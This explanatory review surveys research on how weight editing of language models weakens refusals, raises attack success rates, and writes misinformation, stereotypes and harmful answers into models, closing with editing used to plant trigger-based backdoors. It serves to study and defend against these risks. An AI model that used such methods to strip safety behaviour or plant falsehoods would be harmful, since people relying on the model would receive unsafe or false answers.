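Wang and colleagues do not state how many harmful requests they used, but the test set probably had about 700. The ASR figures they give to two decimal places, such as 26.71, 32.43 and 10.57 percent, match 187, 227 and 74 unsafe answers out of 700. Every other rate in the paper also fits a whole number of answers out of 700, except 5.8 percent, which would need 40.6.

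That number gives a rough idea of how far two rates could differ by chance. If p₁ and p₂ are the rates before and after editing and n is the number of requests, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n).

For two rates near 12.5 percent, each with n = 700, the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 percentage points. By the usual convention, a difference must exceed about twice that, or 3.5 points, before chance is an unlikely explanation.

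AlphaEdit's increase on Llama after 2,000 edits is 8.7 points, more than four standard errors. The later fall from 21.0 to 17.9 percent is small enough to be noise, though Wang and colleagues suggest that it may reflect a decline in the model's general ability. AlphaEdit's increase of 5.9 points on Qwen after 3,000 edits also looks real, as does NSE's increase of 7.7 points after 3,500.

With MEMIT, by contrast, ASR rose by 2.6 points on Llama and 1.0 point on Qwen, and neither increase is distinguishable from noise. NSE's 4.1-point increase on Llama is borderline, since ASR stayed almost flat for 2,000 edits and rose only at the last measurement.

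This calculation treats the two sets of answers as independent samples, which is probably too cautious. If both models received the same requests, the strength of the evidence depends on how many answers changed in each direction. MEMIT's increase on Llama corresponds to 18 more unsafe answers, 104 instead of 86. The published totals don't show whether 18 answers became unsafe and none became safe, which would be hard to attribute to chance, or whether, for example, 60 became unsafe and 42 became safe, which chance could easily explain.

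The uncertainty could be larger still, because a different sample of facts, or the same facts in another order, might give a different result. Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs of these sequences. However, their paper gives two different ASRs for Qwen after 1,000 harmless NSE edits, 7.4 percent in one table and 9.1 percent in another.

Classifier errors are also a concern, because an accuracy of 97 percent implies about 21 wrong labels in 700, more than MEMIT's whole increase on Llama. Errors that affect the edited and unedited models equally would largely cancel in the comparison, but editing can change how a model writes, and the classifier may mislabel odd or broken text more often.

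GPT-5's harm scores could serve as a check on the classifier, since they were close to the average scores that three people gave to answers to 100 harmful requests. For Qwen after AlphaEdit edits, for instance, the three people's averages were 2.74, 3.05 and 3.06, and GPT-5's was 2.91. On Llama, GPT-5's average score was 1.68 before editing and between 1.65 and 1.68 after 1,000 harmless CounterFact edits, which agrees with the small changes in ASR. But Wang and colleagues report no GPT-5 scores for 2,000 or more harmless edits, where the ASR measured by the classifier increased.

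Making 1,000 harmless edits with ZsRE also seems to have little effect on the attack success rate (ASR). After the edits, ASR was 13.0 to 14.4 percent on Llama and 9.3 to 12.1 percent on Qwen, depending on the editor. All six rates are within the noise around the unedited models' rates.

### Fifty harmful edits and 2,000 harmless ones

To study harmful edits, Wang and colleagues built Mal-KSet, a set of 500 such edits. They drew harmful questions from BeaverTails, an existing safety dataset, in 14 categories that include fraud, self-harm, privacy violations and hate speech. GPT-5 wrote an affirmative answer to each question, which became the target of the edit. One short example changes the answer to "Are you a racist?" to "Yes".

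They then made 1,000 edits per run and varied only the share from Mal-KSet. The rest were ordinary CounterFact facts. The table shows ASR in percent.

| Model and editor | No harmful edits | 5% harmful | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit | 14.0 | 45.0 | 39.1 | 54.1 | 61.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | 12.4 | 25.9 | 32.6 | 50.0 | 55.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, NSE | 13.0 | 28.7 | 37.1 | 37.4 | 54.7 |
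| Qwen3 4B, AlphaEdit | 9.6 | 23.6 | 45.3 | 53.6 | 31.0 |
| Qwen3 4B, MEMIT | 8.7 | 10.9 | 14.3 | 21.6 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3 4B, NSE | 9.1 | 25.7 | 26.9 | 29.7 | 39.1 |

With AlphaEdit on Llama, replacing 50 of the 1,000 harmless edits with harmful ones raised ASR by 31 points, while 2,000 harmless edits had raised it by 8.7 points. The harmful edits therefore raised ASR about 140 times as much per edit. This ratio is only illustrative because neither effect grows linearly, but it shows that the content of the edits mattered much more than their number.

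The paper does not state whether the test excluded the questions in Mal-KSet. If it did not, some of the unsafe answers could be successful edits. But even if all 50 edited questions were among the 700 test requests, they could account for at most 7.1 of the 31 points, so most of the new unsafe answers must have been to requests that no edit mentioned. The average harm score assigned by GPT-5 also rose, from 1.68 to 3.31.

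After runs in which half the edits were harmful, both models gave a home address for Leonardo DiCaprio to someone who wanted to send him a wedding invitation. This happened with all three existing editors. The addresses were probably invented, and one was little more than a string of digits. In another case, Llama edited with NSE first declined to help with fake identities for fraud and then explained how to create one.

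The damage varied with the model. With 5 percent harmful edits, MEMIT's ASR on Qwen rose only from 8.7 to 10.9 percent, which could be noise, while its ASR on Llama more than doubled. AlphaEdit's ASR on Llama was lower with 100 harmful edits than with 50. The difference is slightly larger than the choice of 700 requests would easily explain, so the particular facts in a run, or their order, may change ASR by several points. On Qwen, AlphaEdit's ASR fell when the harmful share rose from 20 to 50 percent, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the model being so damaged that it gave vague answers.

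Harmful edits have a strong effect even without harmless ones. After only 100 edits, all from Mal-KSet, Llama's ASR was 48.6 percent with AlphaEdit and 34.3 percent with MEMIT. Qwen's was 27.0 and 20.9 percent, respectively. The researchers also had another language model try to talk the edited models into unsafe answers over up to ten turns of conversation. After runs with 20 percent harmful edits, this succeeded in 51 of 82 attempts against AlphaEdit's model and 17 of 82 against MEMIT's. These results lack an unedited model for comparison, so they show a difference between editors rather than the total effect of editing.

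Wang and colleagues repeated the mixed runs on Qwen2.5 14B Instruct, the largest model they tested. With 5 percent harmful edits, AlphaEdit's ASR rose from 11.7 to 20.1 percent and MEMIT's from 12.7 to 24.3 percent, so the larger model did not prevent the damage. For harmless edits, the 14B results stop at 1,000 edits and the paper gives no ASR for the unedited model, so these figures don't show whether larger models keep their refusals better over long harmless sequences. All the models in the safety experiments discussed in this section are open and have at most 14 billion weights, so any conclusion about the much larger models in commercial products is an extrapolation.

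### Refusals beyond 5,000 edits

A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate (ASR) of zero, a perfect score, but be useless, so XSTest also counts refusals of harmless requests as failures.

*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* includes XSTest results for up to 10,000 CounterFact edits. Only Llama 3 8B had a high XSTest score before editing. The table compares its scores on XSTest and BoolQ, the reading comprehension test, both from 0 to 1.

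| Llama 3 8B | Unedited | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| BoolQ | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

Suresh and Hariharan describe the XSTest score as stable until about 5,000 edits, but it dipped to 0.70 before then and returned to its original value while the model's reading comprehension was getting worse. A real recovery would be surprising under those conditions. The dip overlaps with the range of edits in which AlphaEdit's attack success rate peaked in Wang and colleagues' experiment, but this may be a coincidence, since each study followed a single sequence of edits.

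After 6,000 edits, the score fell to 0.33 and stayed there. A model would get the same score by answering every request, or by refusing every request, on a test with equal numbers of harmless and unsafe requests. If it answered them all, its precision on the requests it should answer would be 0.5 and its recall would be 1, which gives an F1 score of 0.67. Its F1 score on the requests it should refuse would be zero, so the average of the two would be 0.33.

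This reading is an inference, because the study does not specify how it averages F1. But it fits the study's other two-way tests, where scores of 0.33 recur once a model has deteriorated, as one would expect if the model gave the same answer every time. If the inference is right, Llama 3 8B had stopped telling safe requests from unsafe ones by 6,000 edits. The score does not show whether it was answering every request, which would be dangerous, or refusing every request, which would only make it useless.

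The BoolQ score fell from 0.61 to 0.15 at the same step, so the sudden drop on XSTest is better evidence of a general breakdown than of specific damage to refusals.

The other models, GPT-J, GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 3B, add little evidence because their scores had little room to fall. They started between 0.39 and 0.42 and ended at 0.33. Suresh and Hariharan note that all the models converged on a similar score, and suggest that behavior of this kind may be less sensitive to editing than knowledge is. But if 0.33 is the score of a model that treats every request alike, the convergence shows only that all four had dropped to that baseline.

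### Earlier results on TruthfulQA and ToxiGen

In an earlier study of general abilities, from 2024, Li and colleagues also tested edited versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on TruthfulQA and ToxiGen. They concluded that even a few dozen edits can compromise a model's safety, including in chat models with safety training.

The two tests are meant to show how edited models handle malicious prompts and adversarial input, but neither measures refusal. A lower score may only mean that the model has become worse at recognizing a common misconception or at telling toxic statements from harmless ones.

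Li and colleagues also found that safety scores improved at 100 edits for many editing methods. They suspect the edits had badly disrupted the model's knowledge. This is plausible because a model that guesses gets half the ToxiGen statements right on average, so it can outscore a working model that leans toward the wrong answer. After 100 ROME edits, Llama 2 scored almost zero on MMLU, so a better safety score would be very weak evidence that the model had become safer.

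The study deserves credit for raising the question early, but its evidence on refusal is much weaker than a count of unsafe answers to harmful requests. Later ASR measurements don't support its claim about "dozens" of edits, since 500 harmless edits made no clear difference. They don't refute the claim either, because the studies used different models and editors.

### Small weight changes can also make a model safer

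Editing can also make a model refuse more often. Wang, Zhang and colleagues introduced DINM (Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring), an editor designed to make a model safer using a single example. The example pairs a harmful request, wrapped in an attack prompt, with a safe answer and an unsafe one.

DINM works in two steps:

1. It runs the safe and unsafe answers through the model and finds the layer at which their hidden states differ most.
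2. It adjusts the second feed-forward matrix in that layer by gradient descent until the safe answer becomes more likely. A penalty keeps the model's response to an unrelated ordinary question close to the original.

This is the same kind of matrix that ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit change. The researchers tested the edited model on harmful questions in nine categories, combined with 48 attack prompts. They measured how often it stayed safe on several kinds of input that differed from the example, and averaged the results. This average rose from 43.5 to 86.7 percent on Llama 2 7B Chat and from 47.3 to 96.8 percent on Mistral 7B. For new questions combined with new attack prompts, the Llama figure rose from 21.2 to 77.5 percent.

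Alongside this improvement, Llama's accuracy on factual questions fell from 55.2 to 53.4 percent and Mistral's from 51.2 to 47.5 percent, and both models became worse at summarizing. None of the side-effect measures counted refusals of harmless requests, so an overcautious model would not have lost points directly. DINM also adds to every request a sentence that asks for a correct answer if the request is reasonable. The researchers say this sentence helps the model refuse, so it may account for part of the gain.

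Even with these reservations, the experiment shows that changing one matrix, based on one example, can alter a model's response to many seemingly unrelated harmful requests. MEND, an editor built for facts, also raised Llama's average on this test, to 62.5 percent. Weight edits can therefore easily change refusal behavior. Whether an edit strengthens or weakens refusal seems to depend largely on whether its example trains the model to refuse or to comply, and an ordinary fact does neither.

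### What harmless fine-tuning suggests

Fine-tuning on harmless examples can also weaken refusals. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Offset Learning* that the harmfulness of the examples matters less than the change in behavior they require. If a model would initially refuse a harmless request that the training example answers, it learns to replace a refusal with an answer, and this can carry over to harmful requests.

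Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on harmless instructions with alarming keywords inserted, keeping the original harmless answers. When four keywords were scattered through each instruction, the model initially refused 91 percent of a sample of the instructions. After fine-tuning, it failed to refuse 69 percent of a standard set of 520 harmful requests. When the same four keywords were at the end of each instruction, the model initially refused 94 percent, but after fine-tuning it failed to refuse only 5 percent of the harmful requests. The researchers' explanation is that the model can learn to ignore keywords in a fixed place without changing its other refusals.

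Before fine-tuning, one scattered keyword caused refusals only 33 percent of the time, and the failure rate after fine-tuning was 11 percent. Serious damage therefore seemed to require both a large change from refusing to answering and no shortcut. Each combination had only one run, so the large differences are more reliable than the small ones.

This account fits the contrast between harmful and harmless edits. Mal-KSet replaces safe responses with affirmative ones, on questions from 14 categories with no obvious surface feature in common. CounterFact changes the completions of prompts that a chat model has no reason to refuse, so its edits do not teach the model to stop refusing. For example, one edit changes the completion of "The headquarters of Gazi University is in" from Ankara to Glasgow.

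If so, the account does not explain why 2,000 harmless AlphaEdit edits raised Llama's ASR by 8.7 points. Measuring how often the model refuses the edit prompts before any editing would test this. If it almost never refuses them, the increase must have another cause.

The two lines of research measure success differently, so the sizes of their figures can't be compared. Wang, Hu and colleagues count an attack as successful if the answer contains no refusal phrase, while the editing experiments use a classifier that labels answers by their content. Llama's response about fake identities began with a refusal and then gave instructions, so it could count as a failed attack under the first rule and a successful one under the second.

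### Why might harmless facts weaken refusals?

There are at least three candidate explanations for the increase in ASR, and more than one of them could be true.

Edits cause small shifts in the model's outputs for other inputs. These shifts may share a component that points away from refusal, and that component could build up over thousands of edits. This is plausible because DINM's results show that changing one layer can shift refusals broadly. Wang and colleagues also found that steering edits toward a direction associated with refusal lowered the attack success rate, from 42.0 to 31.7 percent in runs on Llama with 20 percent harmful edits. That result shows that pushing toward refusal helps after harmful edits, but nobody seems to have measured whether harmless edits push away from it.

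Edits may make refusal less reliable by damaging the model's general abilities, since a model has to understand a request to refuse it correctly. XSTest and BoolQ scores fell together after 5,000 edits, which supports this explanation for very long sequences. The ASR experiments also show signs of it. On Llama, AlphaEdit's generalization score fell from 94.9 percent at 1,000 edits to 86.9 percent at 2,000, just as ASR peaked. On Qwen, NSE's efficacy fell from 99.2 to 87.8 percent as its ASR rose to 17.4, whereas MEMIT kept an efficacy of 97.4 percent and its ASR barely changed.

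Long sequences of edits can reduce both ability and refusal, but the two do not always decline together. After 1,000 harmless edits, Qwen scored 0.47 on MMLU with AlphaEdit and 0.64 with MEMIT, yet its ASR stayed close to the unedited level with both. Harmful edits can weaken refusal with little loss of ability. When 5 percent of the edits were harmful, Llama's MMLU score with AlphaEdit was 0.54, slightly below the 0.57 it had after harmless edits alone, while ASR tripled.

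AlphaEdit's protected sample consists of encyclopedia text. If that text covers harmful requests and refusals poorly, the safeguard would concentrate the damage on them. The results partly fit this explanation. AlphaEdit raised the attack success rate more than MEMIT did on both models, but on Qwen, NSE raised it about as much as AlphaEdit.

Better evidence comes from a variant of the SAME editor. Wang and colleagues switched off both terms that steer edits toward refusal. This leaves essentially AlphaEdit's formula, but with a protected sample that includes harmful requests the original model had answered safely. When 20 percent of the edits were harmful, this variant had an ASR of 42.0 percent on Llama and 13.3 percent on Qwen, compared with 54.1 and 53.6 percent for ordinary AlphaEdit.

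The gap on Qwen is large, but ordinary AlphaEdit had badly damaged that model, leaving it with an MMLU score of 0.41, so general damage may explain part of the gap. The variant also used only 20,000 Wikipedia samples, so the harmful requests were not the only difference in its sample. On Llama, the ASR of 42.0 percent is still more than three times the original rate. Protecting safety inputs seems to help but not enough, at least when some of the edits are harmful. The comparison has not been made for harmless edits alone, where missing protection would be a more natural explanation.

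A few additions to the same experiment could distinguish these explanations. To test for missing protection, researchers could make 2,000 harmless AlphaEdit edits three times, each time protecting a different sample of the same size. The first sample would contain only encyclopedia text, the second would include ordinary chat requests, and the third would include harmful requests with refusals. If only the third kept ASR near 12.3 percent, the missing safety inputs would be the likely cause. If the chat requests worked just as well, the problem would lie in the conversational format.

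Researchers could test for overlap by measuring how far the edits moved the model's internal vectors along the refusal direction when it reads harmful requests, then removing only the part of the weight change that causes this shift. If the attack success rate returned to its original level while MMLU scores and the new facts stayed as they were, overlap would be the better explanation.

Testing a random weight change of the same size as the edits would help check for general damage. If it weakened refusals as much as the edits did, the effect would not be specific to the edited facts or the refusal direction. Reading the unsafe answers would also help, because a damaged model should give confused instructions more often than a model with intact abilities, whose instructions should be clear and usable. Repeating each sequence with several samples of facts would show whether the peak at 2,000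 edits comes from AlphaEdit or from the particular facts in that run.

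## How edits introduce misinformation and demographic bias

The triple (poor performer in math, gender, female) has the same form as (Panzer 58, entered service, 1958), and no term in the formulas of ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit depends on whether a statement is true or fair. High efficacy on CounterFact shows that editors can write falsehoods into models. The remaining questions are how well editors write harmful statements into models with safety training and how far the effects spread.

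### Writing misinformation

*Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2024) tested five models: Llama 3 8B, two versions of Mistral 7B, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B. The three editing methods were ROME, fine-tuning restricted to one layer, and in-context editing.

Some of the statements were common misinformation, such as the claim that vaccines contain microchips. Others were specialist misinformation from chemistry, biology, geology, medicine and physics, such as "Osteoblasts impede myelination". Besides efficacy and generalization, the researchers measured portability, which here mostly means success on questions that use another name for the subject, such as "What do immunizations contain?"

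ROME edits that inserted common misinformation into Llama 3 8B reached 90 percent efficacy, 70 percent generalization and 72 percent portability. Before editing, the model gave the false answers only 1 percent of the time. Edits that inserted specialist misinformation reached 52, 47 and 29 percent on the same three measures. The table shows averages over all five models, in percent.

| Editor | Common: efficacy | Common: generalization | Common: portability | Specialist: efficacy | Specialist: generalization | Specialist: portability |
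|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 73.6 | 48.6 | 50.4 | 65.2 | 47.6 | 15.6 |
| One-layer fine-tuning | 60.2 | 44.6 | 48.6 | 50.6 | 36.6 | 31.6 |
| In-context editing | 92.2 | 76.8 | 84.8 | 88.6 | 82.8 | 53.4 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that specialist misinformation is harder to edit into a model. With ROME, the difference is mainly in portability. Generalization is almost the same for both kinds of misinformation, and on Alpaca and Vicuna the specialist statements had higher efficacy. One possible reason for the lower portability is that a model may not know that two rare technical terms mean the same thing, so an edit to one cannot carry over to the other.

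No model resisted all three editing methods. ROME reached only 45 percent efficacy on Alpaca with common misinformation, but fine-tuning reached 78 percent. The order was reversed on the older Mistral, where fine-tuning reached 29 percent and ROME 85 percent. In-context editing has the best averages, but the edit lasts only while the statement stays in the prompt, so nobody can distribute it in a model that others download.

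### One biased sentence and unrelated questions

Edits introduced stereotypes as easily. Chen and colleagues described a math class with two new students, a girl and a boy, and asked for the gender of the poor performer. The unbiased answer is that it is unknown. Llama 3 8B gave the stereotyped answer to 44 percent of such gender questions before editing and 92 percent after a ROME edit. For race, the share rose from 14.8 to 100 percent. Alpaca already gave the stereotyped answer to 76 percent of the gender questions, so its share had less room to rise. Some edits often failed when the wording changed. With ROME on Vicuna, gender sentences reached 96 percent efficacy but 24 percent generalization.

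The results are more surprising for questions unrelated to the biased sentence. The researchers edited a single biased sentence into Llama 3 8B, ran BBQ questions on five topics, and repeated this with five sentences per topic. Before editing, the bias score was 63.8 percent for gender, 29.6 for race, 68.0 for religion, 59.9 for sexual orientation and 78.7 for disability. The table shows the change in percentage points on the topic of the biased sentence and the average change over the other four.

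| Topic of the sentence | ROME: same | ROME: others | Fine-tuning: same | Fine-tuning: others | In-context: same | In-context: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | +22.6 | +11.1 | +18.6 | +11.9 | −0.6 | +0.8 |
| Race | +31.1 | +14.8 | +55.6 | +17.8 | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| Religion | +13.6 | +14.0 | +18.4 | +15.6 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Sexual orientation | +25.7 | +11.3 | +32.1 | +11.6 | +4.1 | −1.0 |
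| Disability | −6.7 | +10.6 | +3.7 | +7.7 | −1.9 | +1.1 |

The two editors that change weights both raised bias scores on unrelated topics, by about 12 points on average for ROME and 13 for fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues call this effect on fairness catastrophic, but the increase may not reflect more prejudice. The score counts any answer that names a person or group as biased, whether or not it matches a stereotype, and counts only answers like "unknown" as unbiased. Each edit replaced "unknown" with a specific answer such as "female", so the model may have learned to stop saying that it lacks information.

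That would explain why a sentence about religion affected the other topics as much as its own, and why sentences about disability could lower the disability score. The effect resembles that of the harmful edits that replaced refusals with agreement and weakened refusal in general. Editing in a counter-stereotype, such as "male" for the person who is poor at math, would test the explanation. If the scores rose just as much, the edit would have damaged the model's caution, not taught it a prejudice. That would still be harmful, because the model would guess about people when it should decline to.

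The size of the effect is also uncertain. All the scores after editing are consistent with a test of 25 questions per topic and 27 for race, so one question is worth about 4 points. *EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists 127 bias records from the same dataset, which matches the total across topics. The direction of the effect is more certain, because ROME raised the score in 18 of 20 comparisons across topics, though these comparisons reuse the same questions and are not independent.

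In-context editing barely changed the unrelated scores, but it was also least successful on this model, with an efficacy of only 64 percent for gender sentences. The conference paper doesn't report bias scores after ordinary corrections, so it doesn't show whether a harmless edit to Llama 3 would also have changed them.

The model's general abilities hardly changed after ROME inserted a biased sentence. Accuracy averaged 62.0 percent on BoolQ (62.4 before), 35.9 on the factual questions of NaturalQuestions (35.8 before) and 85.4 on a test of inference (85.0 before). Ordinary corrections of wrong answers lowered BoolQ accuracy slightly more, to 59.9 percent. The model scored 99.6 percent on GSM8K before any edit, which looks too high for a model of its size and age, so the GSM8K results provide little evidence about the effects of editing.

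### Ordinary edits and unequal effects

Edits can also introduce bias by accident. Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues (2024), in *Flex Tape Can't Fix That*, asked whether ordinary edits about people damage a model's knowledge of some demographic groups more than others. Their dataset, SEESAW-CF, contains 3,516 edits to a person's field of work, citizenship, gender, place of birth or native language. Such edits could be routine, since people change their citizenship and records contain errors.

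One edit changes the native language of the mathematician Thomas Joannes Stieltjes from Dutch to English. The researchers then check other native English speakers, such as Barack Obama. For each of them they compute

D = score of the true answer (English) − score of the alternative (Dutch),

before and after the edit. If D falls, the model has become less confident in a correct fact about someone the edit never mentioned. They average the change within groups defined by race, geographic origin and gender.

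This differs from the CounterFact specificity test, which uses subjects that share the *old* object. Obama already has the new object, "English", so if the edit simply made the model favor "English" for other subjects too, its confidence about him should rise. A fall is harder to explain. Under ROME's formula, it could happen if the edit shifts the output for another subject in the opposite direction, but the experiment does not test this.

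On GPT-J, the three editors produced different patterns:

- Constrained fine-tuning generally did the most damage after edits to language and birthplace, especially for people from North America and Europe.
- MEND lowered confidence in birthplaces for every racial group, and most for Black, Jewish and white people.
- After MEND edits to citizenship, the model became less sure of the citizenship of Black people in African countries and East Asian people in Asian countries. Citizens of North American countries were less affected, whatever their race.
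- MEMIT, like MEND, lowered confidence in the native languages of Black, Jewish and white people.

The researchers suggest that the model had firmer knowledge of people in North America because its training data contained more about the region. This explanation fits the citizenship result, but not the damage from fine-tuning.

They also ran MEMIT on Llama 2, Mistral and the chat versions of both. The instruction-tuned Mistral fared worst, though its confidence held or rose in most cases. It fell in 25.7 percent of the cases grouped by geographic origin, 33 percent of those grouped by race and 37.5 percent of those grouped by gender. The gender figure could be three cases out of eight, which would be too few to support a firm conclusion. Across the models, Black, East Asian and Jewish people were the most affected racial groups. Both Mistral models and the base Llama 2 lost more confidence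 about men than about women.

A second test checks whether the model still gives correct answers about other facts, such as the physicist Lee Alvin DuBridge's field of work after an edit changes his gender from male to female. Halevy and colleagues report that edits to gender, citizenship and birthplace were particularly damaging to such knowledge in several models. A stereotype about women and physics could cause this, but so could ordinary damage from the edit, because MEMIT uses one key for every fact about a subject. Ordinary damage could also explain the effect of birthplace edits, which carry no stereotype about physics as obvious as the one about gender. A researcher could separate the two causes by comparing male-to-female edits with female-to-male edits for people in the same field.

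The models' longer texts give more direct evidence of bias. Edits to gender and citizenship led to more sexist and xenophobic statements in descriptions of the edited people, although a change of citizenship, for example, gives no grounds for such statements. Together, these results are evidence against the claim that a single ordinary edit is value-neutral. The harm depends on the editing method, the model and the edited property, and it doesn't always fall on the groups one would expect.

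### Harmful answers written as facts

Some researchers have used a whole harmful answer as the object of an edit. Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024), in *Sowing the Wind, Reaping the Whirlwind*, made one such edit to Llama 2 7B Chat with ROME. They then asked the model other harmful questions on the same topic and on different topics, and GPT-4 judged the answers. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers on their own question set, NicheHazardQA.

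| Topic of the edit | Same topic, before | Same topic, after | Other topics, before | Other topics, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech and discrimination | 24.6 | 53.4 | 35.4 | 38.1 |
| Fake news and propaganda | 30.1 | 66.0 | 30.4 | 34.5 |
| Cruelty and violence | 30.7 | 52.5 | 33.3 | 35.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and paranoia | 19.5 | 67.3 | 38.7 | 37.3 |
| Control of learners' thoughts and emotions | 30.7 | 38.4 | 24.3 | 29.1 |
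| Advanced weapons technology | 35.3 | 74.3 | 26.4 | 28.5 |

On average, the share of unsafe answers rose by 30 percentage points within the topic and by 2 points elsewhere. Within the topic, 33 percent of answers went from safe to unsafe and only about 3 percent went from unsafe to safe. On other topics, 14 percent became unsafe and about 12 percent became safe, so most of these changes may be random variation in what the model writes.

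This spread is narrower than in the Llama 3 experiments, where 5 percent of 1,000 edits were harmful and refusals weakened broadly. The harmful edits covered 14 categories of harm, and that variety may be why the damage was so general.

The 30-point rise is also the worst case. On the ten broader topics of HarmfulQA, an existing question set, the average rise within a topic was 3 points. On NicheHazardQA, it was 7 points when MEMIT replaced ROME, 8 for Gemma 7B and 3 for Mistral 7B. Changes that small are hard to interpret because the unedited Llama 2's rate of unsafe answers to the conspiracy questions differed between the two comparisons, from 19.5 percent in the one for ROME to 33.3 percent in the one for MEMIT. MMLU accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of its original 46.9 percent.

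Hazra and colleagues edited models to give harmful answers to harmful questions, and a model that learns to give one such answer has learned to comply with harmful requests. They present their result as a paradox in which accurate information makes a model less safe, but these answers were not accurate in the way that a date is. The experiment shows what harmful edits do, and it isn't evidence about edits to ordinary facts, such as who is prime minister.

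Somnath Banerjee, one of Hazra's co-authors, extended the work in a doctoral thesis, *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2025). Banerjee asked questions on seven technological topics and requested answers both as ordinary text and as pseudocode, an outline written like a computer program. These are the average percentages of harmful answers before and after a ROME edit with harmful content.

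| Model | Text, before | Text, after | Pseudocode, before | Pseudocode, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 24.1 | 29.1 | 82.6 | 85.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 9.7 | 30.4 | 47.1 | 87.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 66.0 | 32.4 | 63.2 | 89.5 |

The thesis highlights a rise "from 18.9% to 56.66%", but the two figures don't seem comparable. The first matches the average gap between pseudocode and text in four unedited models, and the second matches, to within rounding, the gap in the edited Llama 2 7B. That model's gap shrank slightly after editing, from 58.5 to 56.6 points.

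The other two models changed much more, but their results are odd. Mistral's harmful text answers fell by half after an edit meant to make it more harmful. After editing, all three models also had nearly the same scores on every topic (for example, 39.2, 40.5 and 41.5 percent for text answers about biotechnology), although their scores had differed widely before. Little can be concluded from the experiment until someone repeats it.

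Banerjee also found that editing barely changed general abilities. MMLU accuracy fell from 45.2 percent to between 44.7 and 44.9, and HellaSwag from 78.6 to about 78. But these measurements come mostly from Llama 2 7B, the model whose harmful answers changed least, so they are weaker evidence of hidden damage than they first appear.

### Reasoning from a planted falsehood

A false fact edited into a model does more harm if the model also uses it in reasoning. Mao and colleagues combined existing datasets into a benchmark of malicious edits and tested edited models on both direct questions and questions that need several steps.

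Editing Llama 3 8B Instruct with ROME raised success on direct questions from 22 to 99 percent. On multi-step questions, the share of final answers that agreed with the false fact rose only from 15.6 to 21.0 percent. The in-context editor IKE raised that share from 13.8 to 30.1 percent. So an edited model will usually repeat the planted claim when asked about it directly, but often won't use it to answer questions that depend on it. That limits the harm somewhat, although a model that doesn't use the false fact may still answer incorrectly.

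In-context methods designed for multi-step questions spread falsehoods further. The best of them, PokeMQA, scored 69 percent on GPT-4 and 70 percent on DeepSeek-R1. With all 3,000 edits in effect, its score on DeepSeek-R1 dropped to 46 percent. Mao and colleagues infer that stronger reasoning can help a falsehood spread. If so, this kind of attack would become more effective as models get better at reasoning. However, they compared only a few models, with different editors, which is weak evidence of a trend.

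They also report that edits resembling real changes in the world carry over better than arbitrary false ones. With ROME on Llama 3, the multi-step scores were 46 percent for the realistic edits and 21 percent for the arbitrary ones. Plausible misinformation may well be easier to edit into a model. However, the comparison includes no scores from before the edits, and a recent model may already have learned some of the real changes in training.

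The multi-step edits come from MQuAKE, which researchers also use for ordinary editing, so most are malicious only in the sense that they are false. ROME was not very precise here either, leaving only 42 percent of unrelated answers unchanged. For bias edits, the benchmark's general-ability scores match those of Chen and colleagues exactly, including the standard deviations, so they do not independently confirm those results.

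### Do edits survive fine-tuning?

People who download an open model often fine-tune it. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects earlier edits across 254 combinations of model, editor, dataset, number of edits and type of fine-tuning. They used ordinary edits from ZsRE and CounterFact, and fine-tuned mainly on common-sense questions unrelated to the edited facts.

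Fine-tuning usually weakened edits but rarely erased them. On ZsRE, efficacy fell by an average of 38 percent of its earlier value after full fine-tuning. It fell by 29 percent with LoRA and 30 percent with DoRA, two methods that use less compute by training small additional matrices. The drop varied widely between models. After 1,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, full fine-tuning lowered efficacy only from 99.1 to 98.7 percent. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2, it lowered efficacy from 93.2 to 24.4 percent.

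AlphaEdit's edits were generally more fragile than MEMIT's. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is because AlphaEdit writes along directions that existing knowledge hardly uses, so fine-tuning can overwrite them without making the model worse at its new task.

Fine-tuning that erases an edit doesn't always restore the original answer. In one case, an edit changed a man's workplace from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model answered London. Edits that made the answer a common word, such as "English" or "piano", tended to last, while edits that made it a rare term tended to disappear. If the same holds for harmful content, a stereotype, whose object is often a common word like "female", might outlast a false technical claim. This is a guess, because the experiments did not include harmful edits. They also did not measure whether side effects such as weaker refusals or higher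 bias scores fade along with the edited fact.

Fine-tuning therefore can't serve as a safeguard. It might remove a planted claim, leave it in place or turn it into another error, and it doesn't protect people who use the downloaded model without fine-tuning it.

### How much risk does editing add?

Youssef and colleagues argue that editing is a serious safety risk. Editing tools are freely available, effective and adaptable to many harmful uses. They also need little compute, and their edits are hard to notice, which makes them attractive to malicious actors. Researchers have also used editing to plant backdoors, hidden behaviors that appear only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Model-sharing platforms let anyone upload a modified model without verification, and few users or institutions are aware of the problem. Youssef and colleagues call for work on tamper-resistant models, countermeasures,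 and securing the places where people share models.

Anyone who has a model's weights could also fine-tune it. If fine-tuning does the same harm as knowledge editing, the absence of knowledge editing would not make the world safer.

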